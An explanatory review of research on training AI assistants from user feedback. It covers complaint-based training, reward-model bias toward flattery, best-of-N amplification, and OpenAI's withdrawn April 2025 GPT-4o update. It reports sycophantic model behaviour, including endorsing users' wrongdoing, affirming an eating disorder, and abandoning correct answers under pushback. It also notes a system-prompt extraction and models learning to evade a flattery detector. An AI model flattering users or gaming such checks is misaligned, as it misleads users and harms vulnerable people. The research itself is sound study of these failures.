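Because of the trouble with praise, the same researchers concentrated on complaints. For example, a user who asked for a chart might then write, "Could you label the y-axis?" The researchers gave the request, the first answer and the complaint to GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the conversations, and had it write the answer that the user should have received. For comparison, GPT-4o-mini also answered the request from scratch, without the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 answers of one type or the other.

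GPT-4 graded the trained models on two tests. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions written for the test, each with a follow-up. WildBench has longer, more complex requests from real users, and the researchers used 500 of them. These are the results for models trained on WildChat conversations; higher scores are better.

| Answers used in training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
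|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| From scratch, random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| From scratch, requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Rewritten using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using users' complaints in training gave both Vicuna and Mistral their best scores on MT-Bench. On WildBench, using the complaints did worse than ignoring them, and Vicuna fell below its starting score. With training on LMSYS conversations, using the complaints again lowered WildBench scores, but it improved MT-Bench scores only for Vicuna. Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model, which requires no user feedback.

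The researchers suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at what users want but haven't said. That may help with a short, vague question. But WildBench users tend to spell out what they want, and a model that adds things they didn't ask for follows their instructions less closely. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, though later work on sorting feedback supports it.

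### Training a model towards its own second thoughts

Rewriting needs a stronger model and replaces the whole answer even if only one word was wrong. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems with a form of self-distillation that trains a model towards what it would have said if it had known how the user would reply.

In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers, "YES, water is wet." The user objects, "I said YES or NO only." Training on this exchange takes four steps.

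1. The model calculates the probability of each token in its answer, given only the conversation before it.
2. The researchers add the user's objection to the prompt, with a note that this is a future message to use as guidance. The model then calculates the probabilities of the same tokens again. It doesn't write a new answer.
3. They compare the two probabilities for each token.
4. They adjust the model, still without the objection in its prompt, to make tokens more likely if the objection raised their probability and less likely if it lowered it.

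Let $p_i$ be the probability of the answer's $i$-th token in the first step, and $q_i$ its probability in the second, when the model can see the user's reply. The comparison in the third step is

$$A_i = \log q_i - \log p_i$$

As an invented example, suppose the model gave "YES" a probability of 0.90 before seeing the objection and 0.95 after. Then $A_i$ is 0.05, so training barely changes the probability of "YES". If the probability of the comma that follows fell from 0.60 to 0.06, $A_i$ is −2.30, and training makes the comma much less likely. The model learns to keep the correct "YES" and stop there.

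When the model in training wrote the answer itself, the procedure has the same average effect as reducing the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its predictions without the reply and its predictions with it:

$$L = \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_i \,\|\, Q_i)$$

Here $P_i$ is the model's full set of probabilities for the $i$-th token without the reply, and $Q_i$ is the set with the reply. Each update changes only $P_i$ and keeps $Q_i$ fixed.

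The method needs no labels for praise or complaint. If a user asks for an email and then asks for 27 × 4, the second request contains almost no information about the email. The two sets of probabilities are nearly equal, so the model hardly changes.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected because they contained feedback. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, rather than the models being trained, so the training only approximated the method above. The table gives two models' scores before and after training.

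| Test | Graded by | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | LLM judge | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | LLM judge | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 |
| Arena-Hard (mathematics and coding) | LLM judge | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | Program | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | Answer key | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 |

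The largest gain was on AlpacaEval, where a language model decides which answer is better. IFEval is stronger evidence of reliability, because a program checks whether the answer obeyed instructions such as a word limit. But it has only 541 prompts, so the larger model's gain of 1.1 points is about six prompts. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the larger model scored 36.6% before training and 36.5% after. When the researchers trained it on randomly chosen WildChat conversations instead, the gains on AlpacaEval and IFEval roughly halved, and its score for mathematics and coding fell slightly.

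Unlike in the eBay study, the gains didn't come from imitating the logged answers. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate them, its AlpacaEval score halved. A stricter control would be to pair each answer with a reply from another conversation and see whether the gains disappeared.

They also show mathematically what the method would aim for under ideal conditions. Suppose users tend to write the replies that serve them best, and the model treats a reply as evidence in exactly the way that probability theory prescribes. Let $p$ be the probability of the whole answer before the model sees the reply, and $q$ its probability afterwards. Then, over all the replies that a user might write,

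$$\text{average of } (\log q - \log p) = r - \log Z$$

Here $r$ is how much the user values the answer, and $Z$ is a normalising term. Training would therefore push the model towards answers that users value, though only roughly, because $Z$ also depends on the answer. Users may value truth, but the formula has no separate term for it. If a user insists that a correct answer about tax law is wrong and the model accepts the objection, training will make the model more likely to give the wrong answer from the start.

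The method is very good at learning one person's taste. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, an LLM judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than 95% of the time after 200 exchanges. The researchers told the judge to consider only style, not correctness.

### Separating errors from preferences

A preference that suits one person can make answers worse for everyone else. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to prevent this by splitting each reply into separate points and having a model sort them into three groups:

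- a Fix is something that every fully acceptable answer to the request needs, such as a correct fact or the length that the user asked for;
- a Spec is an optional improvement that suits the request, such as an analogy with cooking;
- a Null gives no reliable guidance about the request, for example because the user has moved on and wants a poem.

When Qwen3-8B sorted points from real WildChat conversations, it labelled 19% of them Fix, 43% Spec and 38% Null. By these figures, a method that learns from whole replies learns mostly from things other users may not want.

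Li and colleagues use the Fix points to change the model's normal behaviour. They do this with a version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, plus a penalty for drifting from the original model. They use the Spec points to train a second component, which reads each draft answer and either leaves it alone or suggests an improvement. Null points have no effect. The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B after training on real conversations, averaged over five runs.

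| Version | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 82.6 | 44.5 | 62.3 |
| Trained on whole replies | 79.8 | 41.8 | 60.5 |
| Trained on Fix points only | 84.4 | 47.0 | 62.2 |
| Full method | 86.4 | 47.7 | 62.2 |

When Li and colleagues reran Kleine Buening and colleagues' method (second row), the model got worse on every test. The same happened with a larger model, Ministral3-14B. This conflicts with the original results, but the two studies weren't identical. Li and colleagues used a different selection of WildChat conversations and trained only a small set of added parameters. Their Qwen3-8B also scored almost five points lower on AlpacaEval before this training than Kleine Buening and colleagues' did, so the tests differed too. And researchers seldom tune a rival method as carefully as their own. Still, if the benefit of learning from whole replies depends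 this much on the details, a company can't rely on it.

Sorting the feedback helped the model follow instructions. The gain of nearly four points on IFEval amounts to about 21 more prompts out of 541. When Li and colleagues let the Spec points change the model's normal behaviour as well, the score fell to 82.9, close to the untrained model's. This fits the earlier explanation for the losses on WildBench, that a model follows instructions less well when it learns too much from individual users' wishes. Knowledge and reasoning did not improve, and on MMLU-Pro the second component suggested no changes.

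Li and colleagues also give a reason to be wary of tests with simulated users. They had another language model assess the first piece of feedback on each task. It rated 97% of the simulated feedback fully usable, meaning relevant, supported by the answer it criticised, specific and possible to act on. Only 50% of the feedback from real users met that standard, and the model classified 36% as either irrelevant or not supported by the answer.

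### Do LLM judges miss the repairs?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) argue that users' corrections are more valuable than such results suggest, because the corrections do improve answers but the language models that grade the answers often fail to detect the improvement.

To test this, the researchers took 500 difficult requests, mostly about mathematics and coding, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. They had another model plant an error in each answer so they could be sure it was wrong. The model made four versions, which swapped cause and effect, left out a crucial detail, replaced a name or number, or reversed a piece of logic. In one example, a database command that should delete only inactive accounts deletes all of them. The model also wrote a short complaint like one a user might send. The same model and a smaller one then tried to improve the faulty answers, with and without the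 complaint.

| Errors repaired | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Small model, planted errors | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Large model, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Small model, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

On a smaller set of planted errors, even telling the models only that the answer was wrong raised the large model's repair rate by about three percentage points and the small model's by ten.

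Don-Yehiya and colleagues then showed a judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two revisions of the same answer, one written with the feedback and one without it. For the large model's revisions in real conversations, the judge preferred the revision written without feedback 55% of the time and the one written with it 33% of the time. This could be reasonable if both revisions had fixed the error, so the researchers looked separately at cases where only the revision written with feedback had fixed it. The judge chose that revision in 55% of 205 cases with planted errors and 34% of 215 cases from real conversations.

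They offer two explanations. One is that models tend to miss the same errors, so a model that can't find an error when revising an answer also has trouble spotting it when judging. When the large model judged the small model's revisions, it chose the repaired answer 88% of the time if it could fix the error unaided, and 72% if it had needed the feedback. The other is that a model revising without a complaint to guide it makes more changes to tone and formatting, which judges seem to favor.

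Polish probably matters more. When the judge compared original answers with faulty versions that were identical except for the planted error, it chose the original at least 96% of the time for every type of error. Even if all its misses had been among the 205 difficult cases, it would have detected the error in most of them. The judge can therefore detect the error when nothing else differs, but it often misses it when the faulty answer is more polished.

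This bias may have affected earlier research. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, a reward model rated GPT-4o-mini's rewritten answers above answers written from scratch 48% of the time when it was given the complaint, and 19% when it wasn't. But the bias doesn't easily explain the losses on WildBench, because GPT-4 also graded MT-Bench, where the same training raised scores.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any model on the feedback. They show that a user's complaint helps a model repair the answer the user complained about, and they expect the benefit to carry over to training. But a model that fixes one database command after a complaint may be just as likely to get the next one wrong.

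The figures for real conversations are also weaker evidence than those for planted errors. The grading model counted an answer as repaired if the revision addressed the user's complaint. This works well for planted errors, because the researchers knew the right correction, and the grades agreed closely with human checks (a kappa of 0.81). In real conversations, nobody had established that the user was right, so a revision that gave in to a mistaken user counted as a repair. This favours revisions written with the complaint in view. The grades also agreed poorly with human checks (a kappa of 0.24 on 63 examples).

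The same grades determined which 215 real cases the judge should have got right, so some of its apparent mistakes may have been good choices. The 34% figure deserves little weight for that reason. The 55% figure for planted errors is much better evidence that LLM judges miss repairs.

A reward model trained on users' written replies might miss fewer errors, because complaints often name the error. *WildReward* (2026) describes reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on real users' replies without any comparisons by annotators. They matched or beat conventional reward models, including some with 70 billion parameters, and did especially well at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The researchers think this is because users complain about long answers that turn out to be wrong. Heart reactions, by contrast, mostly reflect how an answer made the user feel, and Meta's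 model for predicting them was poor at recognising factual answers.

But these tests measure how well a reward model ranks existing answers. They don't show whether training an assistant to score well with the reward model would make the assistant more accurate. Users engaged less with Meta's twelfth character model, even though its reward model scored it very highly.

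## Why do ratings reward flattery?

Most people like to hear that they are right, so they tend to give slightly higher ratings to answers that agree with them. A reward model trained on those ratings scores agreeable answers slightly higher, and training the assistant to earn higher scores makes it agree more often. The result is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests.

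There is good evidence that people often rate agreement highly and that reward models can learn this preference from their ratings. It is less clear how much of the sycophancy in current assistants comes from training on preferences, because models show some sycophancy before that training begins.

### How people rate an assistant that takes their side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often assistants side with the user. They gave 11 models three sets of messages:

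- 3,027 requests for personal advice;
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from authors whom the community had judged to be in the wrong;
- 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

The researchers write that the models endorsed users' actions "49% more often" than people did, but the 49 is a difference in percentage points. On the advice requests, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models averaged about 87%, which is 48 points higher. (A 48% increase would have taken 39% only to 58%.) *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) cites a press report that fits this reading, in which the most agreeable model endorsed users 94% of the time, 55 points above the human figure. The 49 looks like the average of the 48 points and the models' endorsement rates on the other two sets, 51% and 47%.

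The 87% excludes answers that took no explicit side, which were the majority. For a typical model, only 885 of 3,027 answers counted. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that models still endorsed users far more than people did when the excluded answers were counted in various ways. They also report running the tests between March and August 2025, so the tests cover GPT-4o and GPT-5 but nothing newer.

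The Reddit result is weaker evidence than it looks. When the models had to choose between two verdicts, they cleared 51% of the posters, about what random guessing would produce. When they could answer freely, they cleared 56%. The models often excused behaviour that people condemned, but the cause could be either poor judgement or a tendency to flatter.

Cheng and colleagues tested how people react to an assistant that takes their side. In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Half used a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other half used a version with the opposite instructions. People who talked to the agreeing chatbot trusted it more, rated its answers 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again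 for similar questions. But they also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. A company that looked only at the ratings would have chosen the agreeing chatbot.

The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so some of the gap may come from people disliking the one that condemned them. Cheng and colleagues had considered neutral answers but found that people often took them as approval. A separate experiment by Hall and Hart did include an ordinary chatbot. According to Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, its 438 participants each discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that supported their view, one that challenged it, or a popular model with no special instructions. People liked the supportive chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who got the challenging one felt they had learned more and explained their thinking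 at greater length. The ordinary chatbot's effects were close to those of the supportive one.

People may not recognise this agreement as flattery. When participants wrote down their impressions after the live chats, Cheng and colleagues found that about the same share called the chatbot objective or unbiased whether it was the agreeing one (7%) or the disapproving one (8%). A user who thinks an assistant has weighed both sides and found in their favour has good reason to press thumbs-up.

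### What a reward model learns from these ratings

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the same preference in training data. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset of annotators' choices that Anthropic had published, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful or empathetic the answers were. They then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer the annotator had chosen.

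All else equal, a single feature of an answer changed its chance of being chosen by at most about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Annotators also favoured truthful answers, and truthfulness conflicts with agreement only when the user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. This partly reflects a preference for fuller answers, since the brief corrections gave no reasons. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the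 time. Crowd workers also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers made the test deliberately tough by using the best of 4,096 attempts for each agreeing answer.

Those crowd workers were judging responses to someone else's misconception, whereas a user who presses thumbs-up is judging an answer to their own question and may hold the false belief themselves. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response. They did not test this, but if they are right, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are riskier to use as a reward than annotators' choices.

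Shapira and colleagues also work out when a preference for agreement in the ratings becomes a preference in the reward model. Take a prompt in which the user says something false, and consider all the pairs made up of one agreeing answer and one correction. Let $P$ be the chance that raters prefer the agreeing answer in a given pair. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, an ideal reward model will on average score agreement higher exactly when

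$$B = \text{average of } \log \frac{P}{1-P}$$

is positive. It is not enough for raters to prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten. The logarithm for each of these is 0.20. In the tenth pair, the agreeing answer contains an obvious blunder and wins only 1% of the time, which gives −4.60. The average is then (9 × 0.20 − 4.60) ÷ 10, or −0.28, so the reward model favours corrections.

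A few glaring errors can therefore keep a reward model favouring truthful answers, but only if raters notice them. If raters miss the error in the tenth pair, that pair looks like the other nine, $B$ rises to 0.20, and the reward model favours agreement.

Real reward models show both patterns. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, and the corrections scored higher on the rest.

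### How choosing the best of N answers enlarges a small bias

An invented example shows how a slight bias in a reward model's scores can affect best-of-N sampling. Suppose 20% of an assistant's answers flatter the user and the rest are plain. Each answer gets a quality score that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and flattering answers get 0.06 added to theirs. In a direct comparison, a flattering answer beats a plain one about 56% of the time, which is close to the largest effects in the 2023 study of annotators' choices.

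With two candidates, there is a 4% chance that both are flattering and a 32% chance that only one is. The flattering one wins 56% of those mixed pairs, so a flattering candidate wins about 22% of the time overall (0.04 + 0.32 × 0.56).

For larger N, it helps to notice that only a flattering answer can score above 1. Each candidate has a 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.012 chance of doing so, so the chance that none of the N candidates does is $0.988^N$. If at least one does, a flattering answer is certain to win. If none does, the winner is plain about 80% of the time, as before. For two or more candidates, this gives

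$$\text{share of flattering winners} \approx 1 - 0.8 \times 0.988^N$$

| Number of candidates (N) | Flattering winners |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 4 | 24% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 30 | 44% |
| 100 | 76% |

The bonus for flattery is 0.06 in every row, but it matters more as N grows. With many candidates, the best ones are all good, so the winner depends on small differences. With 10 to 30 candidates, the usual range for rejection sampling, the share of winners that are flattering rises to between 29% and 44%. If the company trains the assistant to imitate the winners and then repeats the process, each round starts from a higher share. With ten candidates and perfect imitation, the share rises from 20% to 29% after one round, 41% after two and 54% after three.

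The exact figures depend on how the scores are spread. If very high scores were more common among plain answers too, the share could rise more slowly or level off. But the direction follows from a general theorem that Shapira and colleagues prove:

$$\text{change in share} = N \times \mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big)$$

Here $g$ is 1 for a flattering answer and 0 for a plain one. $U$ is the fraction of the model's answers that score no higher than the given answer, so it is close to 1 for the highest-scoring answers. The covariance $\mathrm{Cov}$ is positive if flattering answers tend to have higher values of $U^{N-1}$. When $N$ is large, $U^{N-1}$ is close to 0 for all but the top answers, so selection increases flattery if flattering answers are overrepresented at the very top and reduces it if they are underrepresented there.

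The researchers checked this on their factual questions. Picking from more candidate answers produced more sycophancy where the reward model favoured agreement and less where it favoured corrections. The model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before.

A biased reward model can also fail to pick truthful answers when they are available. For the misconceptions test, Sharma and colleagues told a model to flatter, had it write 4,096 answers to each misconception, and had Claude 2's reward model choose among them. The flattering model sometimes corrected the user anyway, so on the hardest misconceptions a perfect judge of truth would have chosen sycophantic answers about 25% of the time. Claude 2's reward model chose them about 75% of the time.

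Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement, but they did not train a model with it. In the earlier business-plan example, the flattering answer earned 1.03 and the accurate one 0.89, so a penalty of 0.14 would make the rewards equal and leave the model giving each answer as often as before. To apply the penalty, the company must detect both that the user is wrong and that the answer agrees, which is difficult. An answer can agree implicitly, for instance through which facts it mentions, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to flatter in ways the detector misses.

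### Does training on preferences cause sycophancy?

The 2023 study found that using Claude 2's reward model to improve answers had mixed effects on sycophancy. Picking the best of up to 32 answers made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during reinforcement learning, the model repeated users' mistakes more often, and its feedback on their writing depended more on whether they said they liked it. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning. Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier training probably contributes too, but that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have trained it away.

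Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, looked for the training stage at which sycophancy appears. They used multiple-choice questions to measure two kinds of sycophancy in 13 versions of open models from five families. Some versions had only learned to predict text, some had also learned to imitate good answers, and some had then been trained on preferences.

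Every model, including those trained only to predict text, gave weight to a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B". They gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who was usually wrong. Some of this is sensible, since a professor's opinion is evidence.

Later training often made this sycophancy look smaller than it was. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim shifts it by more than that answer's lead over the alternative. If the lead is 1 on a logarithmic scale and the claim is worth 2, the model switches. If training increases the lead to 5, the same claim no longer changes the answer, even though it still shifts the model by 2. Yao and colleagues found that later training increased the typical lead by a factor of between two and twenty, while accuracy mostly changed by only a few points. A larger lead makes the model less likely to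 accept any suggestion, including a correction when its answer is wrong.

The second kind was giving up a correct answer when the user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The text-prediction models mostly kept their answers, not counting one that the researchers had to exclude because it stopped replying with a letter. Every model with further training gave up correct answers more often than the text-prediction model it came from, even when the two had been equally sure. The fully trained models typically gave up more than half of the correct answers they had been unsure of, and between 6% and 52% of those they had been most sure of. When the user replied with a different answer, the models with further training switched to it 61% to 100% of the time.

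Models also learned this habit outside preference training. In the Tülu 3 family, the model gave in most after learning to imitate good answers, and preference training then reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 family, the problem grew at every stage. The effect of preference training thus depends on the data and the method, and a company could remove any bias toward flattery from its ratings and still have an assistant that gives in too easily.

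The models Yao and colleagues tested were fairly small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters in the main tests, and answered with a single letter without reasoning first. The study also didn't isolate the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings collected in a live product. The results count against the idea that preference ratings explain all sycophancy, but they don't rule out a large effect in a particular model, such as the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

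### Thumbs on real conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, the study of rated Claude interactions, comes closest to showing what users reward in practice. It graded each conversation's risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as a mild risk to the user's beliefs, and confirming a delusion as a severe one. For all three kinds, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average, but those in which users already regretted acting on the advice got one less often.

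Flattery was a large part of the risk. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, Claude most often distorted beliefs by validating what the user already thought, for instance by replying "CONFIRMED" to a theory about being followed. Users usually sought this validation and built on it. Severe distortion of beliefs was rare, occurring in 0.076% of conversations.

The ratings can't show that users preferred the distortion. The study treats each rating as applying to a whole conversation, so a user who pressed thumbs-up may have liked a different part of it. Users also had no more honest answer to compare it with. The topic of a conversation may affect its rating too. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software. If people rate conversations about their lives more favorably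 than conversations about code, the risky conversations will get better ratings whatever Claude writes.

The researchers also used invented prompts to test a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Its scores were roughly neutral, sometimes favouring the answer with the greater risk of distortion. Training an assistant on neutral scores shouldn't make the problem much worse, but it won't correct a habit the assistant already has.

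### When agreement is welcome

Not all agreement is sycophancy. An assistant should agree with a user who is right, and someone who has had a bad day may want sympathy more than analysis. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticise sycophancy research for labelling answers as sycophantic without studying how people perceive them.

Warmth also seems to do less harm than endorsement. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave 804 people a made-up conflict and an answer that either took their side or didn't, in either a friendly or a machine-like tone. The friendly tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, whereas taking their side had a large effect on both. An assistant could therefore be kind to users while telling them they owe someone an apology. But the company can't tell from a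 thumbs-up whether the user liked the warmth or the endorsement.

Users don't always reward more flattery. The April 2025 version of GPT-4o provoked a public backlash for flattering people too much. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) tested AI advice on 1,500 people across 30 kinds of decision and found that they did not prefer a more sycophantic assistant. The standard assistant flattered people and gave them extra arguments for whatever they already favoured, but it also gave them useful information, which usually outweighed the flattery. On average, its advice moved people away from their first leanings. Making the assistant more sycophantic weakened the benefit of its advice.

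These results seem to conflict with those of Cheng and colleagues, but the experiments differed. Schwardmann's covered many kinds of decisions, including some with objectively right answers, where good information is obviously useful. Cheng and colleagues asked people about conflicts where their own conduct was in question, and compared approval with disapproval. People may well want information when they choose between options, but reassurance when someone blames them. If so, the bias in a company's ratings depends on what its users talk about, and an average over all conversations could hide it.

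People can also have good reasons to let an assistant decide. *Who's in Charge?* accepts that adults sometimes choose to hand authority to others, and that the high ratings may reflect a lasting wish to defer. By the study's definition, deferring isn't harmful in itself. Someone who hates writing loses nothing by letting Claude write a difficult message if they agree with every word, but someone who sends the same message and later thinks "it wasn't me" has lost something. Both may have pressed thumbs-up when they got the draft, so the rating doesn't show which of them was harmed.

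## What went wrong with the GPT-4o update of April 2025?

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. In training, several changes had together weakened the reward that limited sycophancy. Then, when deciding whether to release the model, OpenAI gave more weight to favourable A/B tests than to staff testers who felt that something was off.

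### From release to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. It expected the change to be fairly subtle, but users noticed quickly. In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) describes asking for feedback on an outline and getting increasingly extravagant praise, including "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that when another user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". *OpenAI Says It's Identified Why ChatGPT Became a Groveling Sycophant* (Tangermann) describes a user who had chosen to save a toaster over three cows and two cats, and whom ChatGPT told that this wasn't wrong, "just revealing".

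Some answers were dangerous. Bloomberg reported on a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", which *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reprints. OpenAI wrote that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. People shared these examples because they were striking, so the examples don't show how often the model behaved this way.

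By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted both versions. According to Goldman, the old one included the instruction "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one included "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". A new system prompt takes effect quickly because it doesn't change the model's parameters, but for the same reason it can't remove a habit the model learned in training. On Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

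The previous version, which OpenAI had released in late March and staff called GG, also flattered people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders began getting emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them like no one else and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman later wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. But GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains by returning to one of them.

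### The failure in training

OpenAI first explained the problem on 29 April, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. It wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its fuller account of 2 May listed changes meant to make better use of user feedback (including the thumbs reward), memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and more recent data.

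Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company thinks that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

A small example with invented numbers shows how changes that each pass a test alone can fail when combined. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.10 below an honest one, and each of three changes gives the flattering answer an advantage of 0.04. The honest answer still leads by 0.06 with one change and by 0.02 with two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.02, so training makes flattery more common. The real changes were less simple, since memory and newer data are not rewards.

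OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs reward. The simplest such experiment would compare two copies of the model that differ only in whether training included that reward. OpenAI would need eight copies to separate the effects of all three changes and their combinations.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when OpenAI staff examined what went into the update, they found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This is a firmer conclusion than OpenAI published. However, the March version was also sycophantic, and the thumbs reward was new in April. Something else must have contributed, unless OpenAI had already used thumbs ratings in another form. It may have, because the 29 April post describes them as a regular part of how the company teaches its models. The thumbs reward probably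 made an existing problem worse, but nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much.

### The failure in the release decision

OpenAI made many candidate versions of the update and chose a handful that scored high on intelligence and safety. It then A/B tested these on some users, and a version that staff called HH performed best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

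OpenAI calls its hands-on staff tests "vibe checks". A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says that some testers felt the model was "slightly off" but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal tests. Either way, OpenAI knew about the testers' unease and released HH because users had liked it.

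None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged it, and staff were researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research had not yet become part of the release process. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

The A/B test accurately measured users' preference for HH. But it could not provide an independent check on the training, because OpenAI used thumbs ratings both as a reward in training and as a measure in its A/B tests. Flattery may also have made users more likely to return.

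The programmer Simon Willison thinks the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the staff's vibe checks. A few staff members are not a representative sample of users either, and giving them a veto would sometimes block good models. But in this case they reported a problem that none of the measurements covered, and a more specific test could have shown whether they were right.

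User approval thus helped cause the fault that user complaints later helped expose. The approval and the complaints may have come from different users, since the people who complained on social media were ChatGPT's most vocal users. But one person can also react both ways. Goldman admits enjoying the compliments at first, then wondering whether ChatGPT would ever call an idea second-rate. A thumbs-up records the first reaction to a single answer, but no button records a doubt like Goldman's, which came only after many answers.

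### Should thumbs be a reward at all?

Some critics think OpenAI's mistake was to use thumbs ratings as a reward at any weight. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, called any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, argued that rewards should never come from users. A model that learns to cheat on a measure of users' reactions does so by manipulating people, whereas one that learns to cheat on a mathematics test produces faulty answers.

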